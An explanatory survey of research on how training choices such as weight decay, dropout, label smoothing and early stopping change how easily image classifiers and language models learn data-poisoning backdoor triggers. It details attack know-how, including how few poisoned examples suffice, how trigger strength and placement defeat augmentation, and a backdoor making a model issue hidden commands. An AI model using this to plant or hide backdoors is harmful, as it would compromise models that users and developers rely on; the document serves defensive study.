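# How training choices affect how easily neural networks learn backdoor triggers

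## What is a backdoor trigger, and how is the ease of learning one measured?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network give an output chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The network behaves normally on other inputs. Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means slipping a small number of altered examples into the training data. Large training sets come from the public web, contractors and crowds of users, and nobody inspects every item.

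How easily a network learns such a rule depends partly on the attacker, who chooses the trigger and the number of poisoned examples. It also depends on settings that engineers choose for other reasons, such as the size of each training update or the penalty on large weights. Much of the evidence on those settings comes from studies of small image classifiers done between 2020 and 2023. Work from 2025 and 2026 examines language models and federated learning, in which many users' devices train one shared model.

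### A patch in the corner

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of color photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as bird, frog and airplane. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker picks 75 training images at random, overwrites a 3×3 square (9 of the 1,024 pixels) in one corner of each with a black-and-white pattern, and changes each label to "bird". An engineer who doesn't know about the changes then trains a classifier on the whole set. The classifier recognizes ordinary photographs as well as one trained on the unaltered set, but it labels a photograph of a frog as a bird if the pattern is in the corner. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran this attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for it to work.

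The method goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who in *BadNets* built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. In their setup, the attacker wants the model to misbehave when the trigger is present but stay accurate on the images the user holds back for testing, since the user would otherwise reject it. Because the model stays accurate on those images, ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

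Attacks that change labels, such as by labeling a frog "bird", are called dirty-label attacks. Anyone who looks at the frog can see that its label is wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images, with the worst-fitting labels first. The top 300 images included about 20 of the poisoned ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker alters only examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. In the running example, the attacker adds the patch only to real birds.

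When Turner and colleagues simply added the patch to a quarter of the target class, 1,250 images, the attack worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can already recognize a bird by its shape and plumage, so the patch adds almost nothing. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, so that a network would struggle to classify them but a person would still see birds. With that change, patching 75 images was enough for the attack to work more than half the time for half of the classes. The trained network classified the distorted images well with the patch and badly without it, which suggests that it was relying on the patch. A trigger has to be useful to the network during training, and training settings affect backdoors largely by changing how useful a rare shortcut is.

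### The training loop

Training adjusts a network's parameters (its weights, written θ) so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The computer does not work through the whole training set at once. It draws a small group of examples, a batch, works out the direction in which the parameters would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, and takes a step that way:

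θ_new = θ_old − η · (gradient of the loss on the batch)

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. Turner and colleagues used batches of 50, so an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 1,000 steps, and their 100,000 steps were 100 epochs. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and cut it twice, to 0.01 and then 0.001. With 75 poisoned images in the training set, a poisoned image appears about once every 13 batches, and the network trains on each one 100 times over the whole run.

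Regularization is any measure that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Often it is an extra term in the loss. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

loss on clean examples + β · loss on poisoned examples + λ · Ω(weights)

where Ω grows with the size of the weights and λ sets how heavily that size counts. The weight β is a device for analysis: at 0 the poison has no influence, at 1 it counts in full. The formula shows why regularization might matter here at all. Learning the backdoor lowers the middle term, but if it takes larger weights to do so, the last term goes up, and with a large enough λ the trade may not pay.

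Many models are trained in two stages. Pretraining builds general abilities from a very large dataset, and fine-tuning then adapts the model with a much smaller one. An attacker can poison the data in either stage. Fine-tuning on clean data may also gradually remove a backdoor learned during pretraining, so the same run can count as both training and cleanup.

### Attack success and clean accuracy

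The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's output. Turner and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class anyway:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label, given that the true label of x is something else ]

Here T adds the trigger and f is the trained model. *SoK* (Abad, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of trigger designs for image classifiers, gives a formula that does not exclude images already in the target class. On ten equally large classes, an accurate classifier that ignores the trigger would score about 10% by that formula and near zero by the one above, so low published scores are not always comparable.

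Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs. In Turner and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it was 87%, or 92% when training included random flips and crops. The attacks made no visible difference to clean accuracy unless the attacker poisoned an entire class. Any defense also has to be judged on clean accuracy, because a defense could prevent a backdoor by stopping the network from learning anything at all.

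Attack success rate and clean accuracy have to be defined somewhat more loosely for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model switches, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts on which it doesn't. This clean accuracy doesn't measure whether the model got worse at other tasks, so they also ran standard benchmarks on one poisoned model, a version of the open model Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters. None of its scores changed by more than about one percentage point.

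### How much poison an attack needs

"Vulnerable to backdoors" can mean that an attack needs little poisoned data, that the network learns the backdoor quickly, or that the backdoor persists through later training. A network can be vulnerable in one of these senses but not another, and papers do not always specify which one they measured.

The most convenient measure of how much poisoned data it takes to teach a network a trigger is the resistance point, from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Mithridates* (2023). They train the same network many times with more and more poisoned data and plot the attack success rate against the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that are poisoned. The curve starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off. They define the resistance point as the poisoning rate where the steep climb begins to slow, but they also allow a simpler definition, the poisoning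 rate at which the attack success rate has made about half of its full rise. For example, if the trigger yields the target label 10% of the time with no poison and 100% of the time with plenty, the full rise is 90 percentage points, and the simpler definition puts the resistance point at the poisoning rate where the curve crosses 55%.

For their CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary settings the resistance point was 0.006%. That is 0.00006 × 50,000 = 3 images.

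Three images is very few, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deliberately chose an easy trigger. Their pattern covered 5% of the input, more than a realistic attacker would want, to establish a floor below which no practical attack should fall. They needed this floor for an automated search for resistant training settings. The resistance point was 0.194% (97 images) for a single-pixel trigger and 0.256% (128 images) for a pattern that changed position and size. A resistance point therefore depends on both the trigger and the training configuration, so comparing two configurations only makes sense if the trigger is the same. Small differences near the bottom of the scale are also unreliable, because the tested poisoning rates began at 0.001%, which is half an image on CIFAR-10.

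Whether one reports the poisoning rate or the poison count (the absolute number of poisoned examples) makes no difference on a data set of fixed size, but it matters a great deal for language models. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Measured by rate, the largest model seems about twenty times easier to poison, although the attacker needed the same number of poisoned documents for both.

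*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning. It studies a backdoor that makes a model issue hidden commands to other software, using 161 runs on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This threshold is several times higher than the 250 that Souly and colleagues found, so the number needed varies between settings. In both studies, extra clean data offered little or no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples.

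### How fast it arrives and how long it lasts

Acquisition means learning the backdoor while poisoned examples are still in the training data. It can be very quick, because a patch that always appears with the same label is much simpler to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases, and in six of them it was almost zero after two epochs.

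Cinà and colleagues instead measure ease of learning by raising the weight β in the formula above from 0 and recording how steeply the loss on triggered test images initially falls. They rescale this "backdoor learning slope" to lie between −1 and 1. It is close to 0 for a model that does not respond to the poison and higher for one that learns the backdoor readily. They describe the slope as a speed, but it measures how quickly the loss changes with the poison's weight rather than with training time. A model with a shallow slope might still learn the backdoor completely when the poison is given full weight.

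Persistence is how long the backdoor survives further training on clean data. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measure it by the 50%-lifespan, which is the number of training rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the attack success rate is still above 50%. If the attack ends after round 1,000 and the success rate is last above 50% in round 1,200, the lifespan is 200 rounds.

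A backdoor that is easy to plant may not last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of simple fixed triggers to 0% in one small language model and below 5% in another. By contrast, the street-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues survived retraining on Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced the network's accuracy by 25% on average. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing poison into the training batches, all of which gave nearly perfect attack success at first. Under clean training, the three backdoors faded at different rates, and one that weakened faster than another at first was later the stronger of the two. They drew no rule from only three cases, but the result suggests that even persistence may need more than one number to describe.

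The invented figures below show how changing one setting can move the measures in opposite directions. The two columns describe the same network, data and trigger, and differ only in learning rate.

| Invented example | Higher learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance point, in images out of 50,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Epochs until attack success passes 50%, with 100 poisoned images | 2 | 6 |
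| Epochs of clean training until attack success falls below 50% | 3 | 30 |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 91% |

The lower learning rate (right-hand column) looks safer in the first two rows because the attacker needs four times as much poisoned data and the backdoor takes three times as long to learn. But small steps can also slow forgetting, and the backdoor lasts ten times longer once learned. An engineer who expects to train once on doubtful data would want the lower rate, while one who plans a long final stage on trusted data might well prefer the higher rate.

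### Resistance by accident and by design

Incidental resistance is protection that comes as a side effect of a training choice made for other reasons. For example, an engineer might penalize large weights to improve accuracy on new images, and the network might then need more poisoned examples to learn a trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this "natural resistance". A deliberate defense is a training method built to prevent or remove backdoors. For example, the method of Li and colleagues sets aside the roughly 1% of training examples that the network learns suspiciously fast, then trains the network to unlearn them. Such methods can withstand far more poisoned examples, but they add training stages and new settings to tune. Incidental resistance requires only different values for settings the engineer has to choose anyway, though those values may still reduce accuracy on clean data.

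Both kinds of protection assume that the defender runs the training. In the original scenario of Gu and colleagues, the attacker trained the model and handed it over finished, so the user could not set the learning rate. In federated learning, the attacker controls training on some devices but not others.

Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Abad and colleagues assume an attacker with no knowledge of the model or the training algorithm. Turner and colleagues assume one who knows both, reasoning that most engineers use the same standard architectures and methods. Their assumption seems safer for incidental resistance, because default settings are public. Their experiments also show that the attacker's knowledge can matter a lot. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images made a patch in one corner almost useless as a trigger. But an attacker who expected the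 flips and crops could put the patch in all four corners instead, and with that trigger, flipping and cropping raised the attack success rate.

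## Does limiting a model's complexity with weight decay slow trigger learning?

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, which is the most common form of the penalty term λ · Ω(weights) introduced above. In simple models, a larger λ makes a trigger harder to learn. There are few direct tests of this effect in deep networks, and the clearest one suggests the opposite.

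### An illustration

The following example is invented. A classifier outputs −1 for frogs and +1 for birds, and it labels an image "bird" whenever the output is above 0. A trigger of size s (how strongly the patch changes the input) appears in a share p of the training examples, all of them frogs that the attacker has relabeled as birds. To fit those examples, the trigger has to raise the output by 2. Suppose the rest of the model stays fixed and training chooses only the trigger's weight v, so that the trigger raises the output by sv. Training then minimizes

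p(2 − sv)² + λv²

where the first term is the squared error on the poisoned examples and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = 2ps / (ps² + λ), so the trigger raises the output by

sv = 2ps² / (ps² + λ)

Without a penalty, the rise is 2, however rare the trigger is. Adding a penalty makes the rise smaller, and the label flips only if the rise still exceeds 1, which requires ps² > λ.

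When s = 1, the attacker needs a poisoning rate above 0.1% (50 images in CIFAR-10) if λ is 0.001, and above 1% (500 images) if λ is 0.01. An ordinary feature of the same size that appears in every example loses only about 1% of its effect at λ = 0.01, because 2/1.01 is about 1.98. The penalty therefore weakens rare features much more than common ones, which gives reason to hope that weight decay protects against backdoors with little effect on ordinary features. However, the attacker can respond with a bigger trigger, since doubling s cuts the required poisoning rate to a quarter.

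The same trade-off appears in a more realistic model. Kernel ridge regression predicts an output by comparing a new input with every training example, and theorists use it as a stand-in for very wide neural networks. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, considers m poisoned examples that lie close together in a training set of n. Their effect on the output at the trigger is proportional to

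m / (nλ + km)

where k is a constant that depends on the kernel. Dividing top and bottom by n gives p / (λ + kp), which has the same shape as the formula in the illustration. The derivation assumes that clean examples have almost no influence on the output at the trigger. The illustration makes a similar simplification by holding the rest of the model fixed, and this turns out to matter for deep networks.

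### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues used backdoor learning curves to study the penalty's effect. These curves plot the loss on triggered test images against β, the weight on the poisoned loss. The backdoor learning slope described earlier is the steepness of this curve at β = 0.

They derive the slope without retraining the model at many values of β. Let w*(β) be the weights that minimize the whole objective. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every β

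∇L_clean + β∇L_poison + λ∇Ω = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to β shows how the best weights move as the poison gains influence:

dw*/dβ = −H⁻¹ ∇L_poison

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the slope of the learning curve is then

dL_test/dβ = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ ∇L_poison

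where L_test is the loss on triggered test images.

The penalty enters through H. If Ω is the sum of squared weights, the penalty adds 2λ to the objective's curvature in every direction, and higher curvature means the weights move less for a given push. The addition makes little difference in directions that many clean examples already constrain, but it can be most of the curvature in a direction that only the trigger uses. In the illustration, the trigger's effect on the output initially grows with β at a rate of 2ps²/λ, so a tenfold larger λ makes it grow one-tenth as fast.

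This expression is an influence function, which estimates how much the loss on one test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. The slope is the sum of these influences over all pairs of a poisoned training image and a triggered test image. Cinà and colleagues flip the slope's sign and rescale it with an arctangent.

Their main experiments used three kinds of linear classifier and a kernel support vector machine (SVM), which can draw curved boundaries between classes. The researchers trained each model on 1,500 images to separate two classes, such as handwritten 7s and 1s or CIFAR-10 airplanes and frogs. For photographs, the models used features from AlexNet, an older pretrained network, instead of raw pixels. The researchers poisoned 10% of the images in most comparisons and varied λ over several orders of magnitude.

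Larger λ made the curves flatter. Over a range of settings, a model was accurate on clean images but largely failed to learn the trigger. Bigger or more visible triggers made this range narrower, as the illustration would suggest. The kernel SVM did best with a large λ and a setting that keeps the boundary smooth, and λ mattered more.

The published 2024 version contradicts itself on which linear models fall in the favorable range. One sentence calls them "low-regularized classifiers", as does the 2022 preprint. Yet both versions advise engineers to regularize as much as accuracy allows, and the learning curves support that advice. The phrase "low-regularized" is probably a mistake. SVM software often sets regularization through C = 1/λ, so a low C means a strong penalty. The paper seems to confuse C and λ elsewhere, since two captions describe the SVM with the larger λ as more complex, which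 would be correct for C but not for λ.

Cinà and colleagues also tracked the size of the weights as β rose. In the linear models, the weights generally grew as the model learned the backdoor, which a penalty on large weights discourages. But a kernel SVM with a very flexible boundary and a small λ learned the backdoor without its weights growing. A model that is already complex enough may be able to learn a trigger without larger weights, and deep networks are very flexible.

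### What the ResNet experiments measured

In their experiments on deep networks, Cinà and colleagues varied the number of epochs and the size of the network, but not weight decay. They treated both epochs and size as measures of complexity. They fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Network and epochs | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Attack success, 15% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Slope, 5% poisoned |
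|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 41.6% | 88.0% | 95.9% | 0.9955 |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97.4% | 0.9986 |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 72.0% | 94.4% | 97.8% | 0.9965 |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 80.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 0.9992 |

At 5% poisoning, attack success was higher with longer training and with the larger network. At 15%, training for 50 epochs instead of 10 raised attack success by less than one percentage point. The networks with the lowest attack success were also the least accurate on clean images, so less complete training may explain some of their resistance.

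The slope is close to 1 in every row. The exact formula is unstable for deep networks, so the slopes in the table were estimated by giving the poison one-hundredth of its full weight. Part of the similarity comes from the arctangent, which pushes all steep slopes toward 1, so the networks differ a good deal more than the published numbers suggest. Undoing the arctangent shows that this small weight lowered the loss on triggered images by about 1.4 for the ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs and by about 8 for the ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs.

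Even so, the slope does not reliably predict whether an attack on a deep network will succeed. ResNet-18 after 50 epochs has a steeper slope than ResNet-50 after 10 epochs, but its attack success rate is 19 points lower. When the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 15%, the slope for ResNet-18 at 10 epochs stayed at 0.9955 while the attack success rate more than doubled. The measure works better for the simple models it was designed for.

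### How trigger strength changes the picture

In the illustration, the attacker has to get ps² above λ. A similar threshold can arise without weight decay. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyzes a two-layer network that reads an image as a set of patches and is trained without a weight penalty. Each clean image contains one of K useful features, so each feature appears in about 1/K of the images. These features all have strength 1. The trigger replaces a background patch. Li and Liu prove that the network learns both the ordinary features and the backdoor if p times the squared strength of the trigger is well above 1/K and some technical conditions hold.

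Here 1/K takes the place of λ. The trigger competes with ordinary features to be learned first, and if those features are rare, the network can learn even a rare or weak trigger about as quickly. The time needed to learn the trigger is proportional to 1/(p · strength³), so a trigger twice as strong takes an eighth of the time. Two of the three powers of strength come from the size of the training updates. The third comes from the random starting weights, which already respond more to a strong pattern than to a weak one. The proof describes how these quantities scale in very large problems and does not give an exact threshold for a real network.

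Li and Liu also trained a ResNet-18 on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images to tell airplanes from birds, and blended a patch into the pictures at different strengths. With 3% of the images poisoned, the attack success rate was 12% at quarter strength, about the same as with no patch. It was 57% at half strength, 96% at three-quarters and 99% at full strength. With 10% poisoned, the quarter-strength patch reached 88%. More poison can make up for a weaker trigger, as both the illustration and the proof imply.

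Their results on training set size fit the illustration less well. If λ stays fixed, the illustration sets a minimum poisoning *rate*, so a larger training set requires more poisoned examples. Granziol's formula implies the same, since nλ grows with n. But when Li and Liu varied the airplane-and-bird training set from 2,000 to 10,000 images, 80 to 120 poisoned images gave attack success rates between 84% and 99% at every size, although the poisoning rate ranged from 6% down to 1%. That resembles the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found for language models. However, all runs had the same number of epochs, so larger training sets also got more training steps, which complicates the comparison. On handwritten digits, 200 poisoned images in a set of 2,000 gave a 69% success rate, while 100 in a set of 10,000 gave 79%. Neither experiment showed the protection from extra clean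 data that a simple penalty would predict.

One reason may be that a deep network learns its own features, whereas the features in the illustration are fixed. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear model with a single artificial neuron that can also respond to the square of one feature. In the linear model, attack success depends on p times the trigger's strength squared, as in the illustration. Once the neuron has adapted its feature to the trigger, its attack success depends on p times the strength to the fourth power. To use a hundredth of the poison, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the neuron. On data modeled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 15% of the time against the linear model and 97%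 of the time against the neuron.

Seddik and Seddik's model contains no penalty, so it does not show how much weight decay would help a network that learns features. It does suggest that thresholds derived for linear models understate the danger. For a trigger of given strength, their formula fixes a poisoning rate rather than a count, so their result does not explain the near-constant poison count in language models, though they propose that it does.

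An attacker can make the trigger stronger in training than in use. For example, they may be limited to a small sticker on a real stop sign but free to exaggerate the sticker in the training images. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that in linear models with a weight penalty, strengthening the training trigger while keeping the test-time trigger fixed first raises attack success and then lowers it. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the images poisoned, averaged over 25 runs.

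In the illustration, the trigger's weight, 2ps/(ps² + λ), is largest when ps² equals λ. If the training trigger is stronger than that, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, but a small weight has little effect when the trigger is modest at test time. If the trigger has size 1 at test time, the label flips only if p exceeds λ, however large the trigger was in training. A larger trigger therefore overcomes the penalty only if it is also larger at test time, which makes it easier to notice.

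### Weight decay in deep networks

Weight decay may not limit a deep network's complexity the way it limits a linear model's. Many networks, including ResNets, contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Halving all the weights that feed into such a layer reduces the weight decay penalty, but the layer cancels the change, so the network computes the same function and can still respond to the trigger exactly as before.

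Shrinking the weights does change how the network trains. When the weights are half as large, the gradient is twice as large, so a step at the same learning rate changes the weights four times as much relative to their size. For these layers, stronger weight decay therefore acts much like a higher learning rate. The illustration doesn't show whether a higher learning rate slows or speeds up trigger learning.

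Granziol and Flynn (2025) tested this directly in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* by training a 110-layer ResNet on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, with 24 runs that combined different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. At normal learning rates and low poisoning rates, lower weight decay reduced attack success, the opposite of what Cinà and colleagues found in simple models. Lower learning rates also reduced attack success, which fits the idea that weight decay acted partly through the effective learning rate, though the experiment did not isolate that mechanism. Because 24 runs allow few repeats of each setting, the results are better evidence that weight decay has no large protective effect than that it is harmful.

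Granziol and Flynn offer another possible explanation, which does not involve normalization. They analyze linear regression on random data with a squared-weight penalty of strength λ, and find that a larger λ reduces the model's alignment with the trigger, though far less than changing the poisoning rate does. But attack success depends on whether the trigger's effect on the output outweighs the rest of the output, and the penalty shrinks both. At settings resembling those for handwritten digits with about 1% of the data poisoned, the rest of the output shrinks faster, so attack success tends to rise with λ.

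The illustration rules this out by assuming that the frog's output stays at −1 whatever the value of λ. Granziol and Flynn's model is unrealistic in the opposite way, because its clean inputs carry no information about their labels, so only noise in the output opposes the trigger. Real images lie between these two cases. A penalty should help when a few strong, common features identify the class. It should help less, or even do harm, when the class depends on many weak features that the penalty suppresses along with the trigger.

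A penalty can also target the model's sensitivity to its inputs. Granziol (2026) adds a term that grows with the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that small changes to an image have less effect. In linear regression, this amounts to a larger λ. In a deep network, it differs from weight decay because a normalization layer cannot cancel it by rescaling. In 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, stronger versions of this penalty lowered attack success but always lowered accuracy on clean test images too. Granziol proves a related result for kernel regression: the stronger the penalty, the less closely the model can fit its training data. The penalty is a deliberate defense and lacks the main attraction of incidental resistance, which might come with almost no trade-off.

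Cinà and colleagues advise regularizing as much as accuracy allows. This is reasonable for an engineer who trains a simple classifier on top of a frozen, trusted network, which is close to the setting they tested. There is much less reason to expect it to work when training a whole deep network, and in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's automated search over training settings, weight decay also had little importance. In federated learning, an attacker's device can skip the penalty. There appear to be no direct measurements of how weight decay affects trigger learning in large language models.

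## Do dropout, label noise and shorter training help?

Dropout, label noise and early stopping change the training signal from each poisoned example, whereas weight decay limits the size of the weights. Shorter training has the best evidence behind it, but it seems to work only when the network already has good features for its ordinary task. Almost nobody has tested dropout by itself, and label smoothing did very little in a direct test.

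A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Under the standard loss, a training step on an image labeled "bird" pushes the bird score up in proportion to

1 − P(bird)

where P(bird) is the probability the network currently gives to that label. For a frog with the attacker's patch, P(bird) starts near zero and the push is strong. It fades as the network learns what the patch means. Dropout changes which units receive the push, label noise and label smoothing change the label it aims at, and early stopping limits how often it happens.

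### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. The weights of a switched-off unit do not change in that step.

The invented frog-and-bird classifier from the discussion of weight decay shows what this might do to a trigger. To fit the poisoned examples, the trigger has to raise the output by 2, and the label flips if the rise exceeds 1. Suppose the trigger acts through k units that contribute equally. Dropout removes each unit with probability q and scales up the survivors by 1/(1 − q), so the average rise, a, stays the same but the actual rise varies from step to step. The average squared error on a poisoned example is then

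(2 − a)² + [q/(1 − q)] · a²/k

and the value of a that minimizes it is

a = 2 / (1 + q/[(1 − q)k])

With the common setting q = 0.5, the rise is only 1 if the trigger depends on a single unit, but 1.82 if it depends on ten. The poisoning rate does not affect the rise, because it multiplies both terms of the error equally. In this simple model, weight decay weakens rare features most, while dropout weakens features that depend on few units, however common they are. Dropout would therefore have little effect on a trigger that many units detect.

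Triggers do seem to have this kind of redundancy. *BeniFul* (2024) tested backdoored ResNet-34 networks, trained on CIFAR-100, by randomly removing outputs of one block of layers at test time. Removing half of them lowered clean accuracy from 79.5% to 77.6% and did not change the success rates of three attacks. Removing 95% cut clean accuracy to 33.4%, but all three attacks worked more than 90% of the time. *BeniFul* interprets this as a sign that the features of triggered images are sparse, but redundancy seems a more natural explanation, since a response confined to a few units would rarely survive the loss of 95% of them.

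These networks had already learned their triggers before anyone removed anything, so the experiment does not show whether dropout during training would have slowed the learning. Some other work studies attacks that exploit dropout itself. In *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the backdoor activates when particular units drop out, with no pattern in the input. In *Dropout Attacks* (2023), an attacker manipulates dropout to ruin the model's accuracy, in some cases on one chosen class. Neither attack shows how ordinary dropout affects an ordinary trigger, and direct evidence on that question is too thin to support a conclusion either way.

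### Label noise and label smoothing

Label noise means replacing a share of the training labels at random. If an engineer gives 20% of the images a random label from ten classes, about 82% of the patched frogs are still labeled "bird", because 80% keep their label and about 2% are randomly assigned "bird" again. Each of the other classes gets only about 2%, so the patch still predicts "bird" well. An attacker who needs 100 poisoned images labeled "bird" after the noise is added would have to plant about 122.

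Label smoothing has the same effect on average as label noise, without the randomness. At a strength of 0.1 with ten classes, the label "bird" becomes a target of 91% for bird and 1% for each other class. The push on the bird score is then 0.91 − P(bird), which reaches zero when the network is 91% confident. This limits the network's confidence, but the attack still succeeds whenever "bird" has the highest score.

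An appendix to *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), a paper mainly about privacy, tests this directly. The researchers trained a ResNet-152 on Imagenette after poisoning 10% of the images with either a small checkerboard patch or a faint noise pattern blended into the whole picture.

| Smoothing strength | Patch: attack success | Patch: clean accuracy | Blended noise: attack success | Blended noise: clean accuracy |
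|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary labels) | 100% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| 0.1 | 98.6% | 80.6% | 98.3% | 80.4% |
| −0.05 | 100% | 14.6% | 48.1% | 72.8% |

Ordinary smoothing made almost no difference. The last row shows negative smoothing, which sets the target for the given label slightly above 100%. It halved the success of the blended trigger but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. With the patch trigger, clean accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. That network probably gave nearly every input the attacker's label, in which case its 100% attack success is little evidence that it learned the trigger.

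The attacks poisoned a tenth of the data, far more than they needed. Smoothing could still somewhat raise the minimum number of poisoned images an attack needs, but finding out would require a test at a much lower poisoning rate. The available evidence on random label noise comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's automated search, which varied many settings together.

### Early stopping

Engineers often stop training when accuracy on held-out validation images no longer improves. This limits how many times the network trains on each poisoned example. But validation accuracy measures performance on the ordinary task and usually doesn't show whether the network has learned the backdoor, so training may stop too late to prevent it.

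Networks learn many triggers within the first few epochs, so they have often learned the backdoor before even a shortened training run ends. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images dropped faster for stronger attacks and for higher poisoning rates. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, attributes this fast learning to gradients early in training. Poisoned examples produced larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients were more similar in direction, probably because every poisoned example pushes the network toward the same class while clean examples push it toward many.

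However, *BackdoorBench* also reports runs with a simple patch in which the network learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, although the attack eventually succeeded. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that poisoned examples are generally easier to learn, but some clean examples end up with a loss just as low. Early stopping could therefore help against some attacks, particularly weak ones with little poison.

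Truong, Jones and colleagues used early stopping throughout *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020). They fine-tuned three pretrained networks (ResNet-50, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile) on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers, which has 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower. Their four triggers were a black square in a fixed place, the same square in a random place, faint vertical sine-wave stripes, and a "low-variance" pattern built from directions in which the training images hardly differ. Poisoned images replaced 10% of the target class, or about 2% of all training images for Flowers and 1% for CIFAR-10.

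Truong and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, which happened after 15 to 27 epochs on average, depending on the network. By then the black square worked 75% of the time on Flowers with ResNet-50, 65% with NasNet and 33% with NasNet-Mobile. On CIFAR-10, the stripes worked 90%, 63% and 79% of the time with the same three networks. Only some combinations failed, such as the low-variance pattern on NasNet, which worked 6% of the time on both datasets. Early stopping clearly did not prevent the attacks, but it may have reduced some of these figures, which Truong and colleagues did not compare with results from longer training.

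### Truong and colleagues' four regularizers

Truong and colleagues also tested four regularizers that act on the network's last hidden layer or on its class scores:

- Logit squeezing penalizes large class scores, which discourages confident answers.
- Manifold mixup averages the hidden representations of two images and averages their labels in the same proportion. (Mixup on the input images is a form of data augmentation.)
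- Contrastive loss pulls the representations of images with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart.
- Soft nearest neighbors loss depends on how often an image's closest neighbors in a batch share its label.

This comparison used only ResNet-50, the Flowers dataset and the black square trigger, with 50 networks trained for each regularizer and 50 with none. Without a regularizer, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average. Soft nearest neighbors loss reduced this to 51%, though its results varied more from run to run than those of the other methods. Contrastive loss and logit squeezing reduced it by less. Manifold mixup did not reduce it, and according to the paper's summary, some regularization can raise attack success slightly. All the regularizers except manifold mixup reduced clean accuracy a little.

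The result for manifold mixup makes sense, because a half-strength trigger comes with a half-strength target label, which preserves the link between them. It is less clear why soft nearest neighbors loss succeeded. The usual version rewards neighbors that share a label, but the formula in the paper rewards neighbors with different labels, which would mix the classes. The formula may be a misprint, or the researchers may have used it as printed. Contrastive loss pulls a tulip mislabeled "rose" toward the real roses, so one might have expected it to help the attacker.

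Small differences also warrant some caution, because elsewhere in the same study ResNet-50 averaged 75% instead of 82% with the same trigger and dataset and no regularizer. The drop to 51% is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one network and one trigger, and it doesn't support any conclusion about dropout or label noise.

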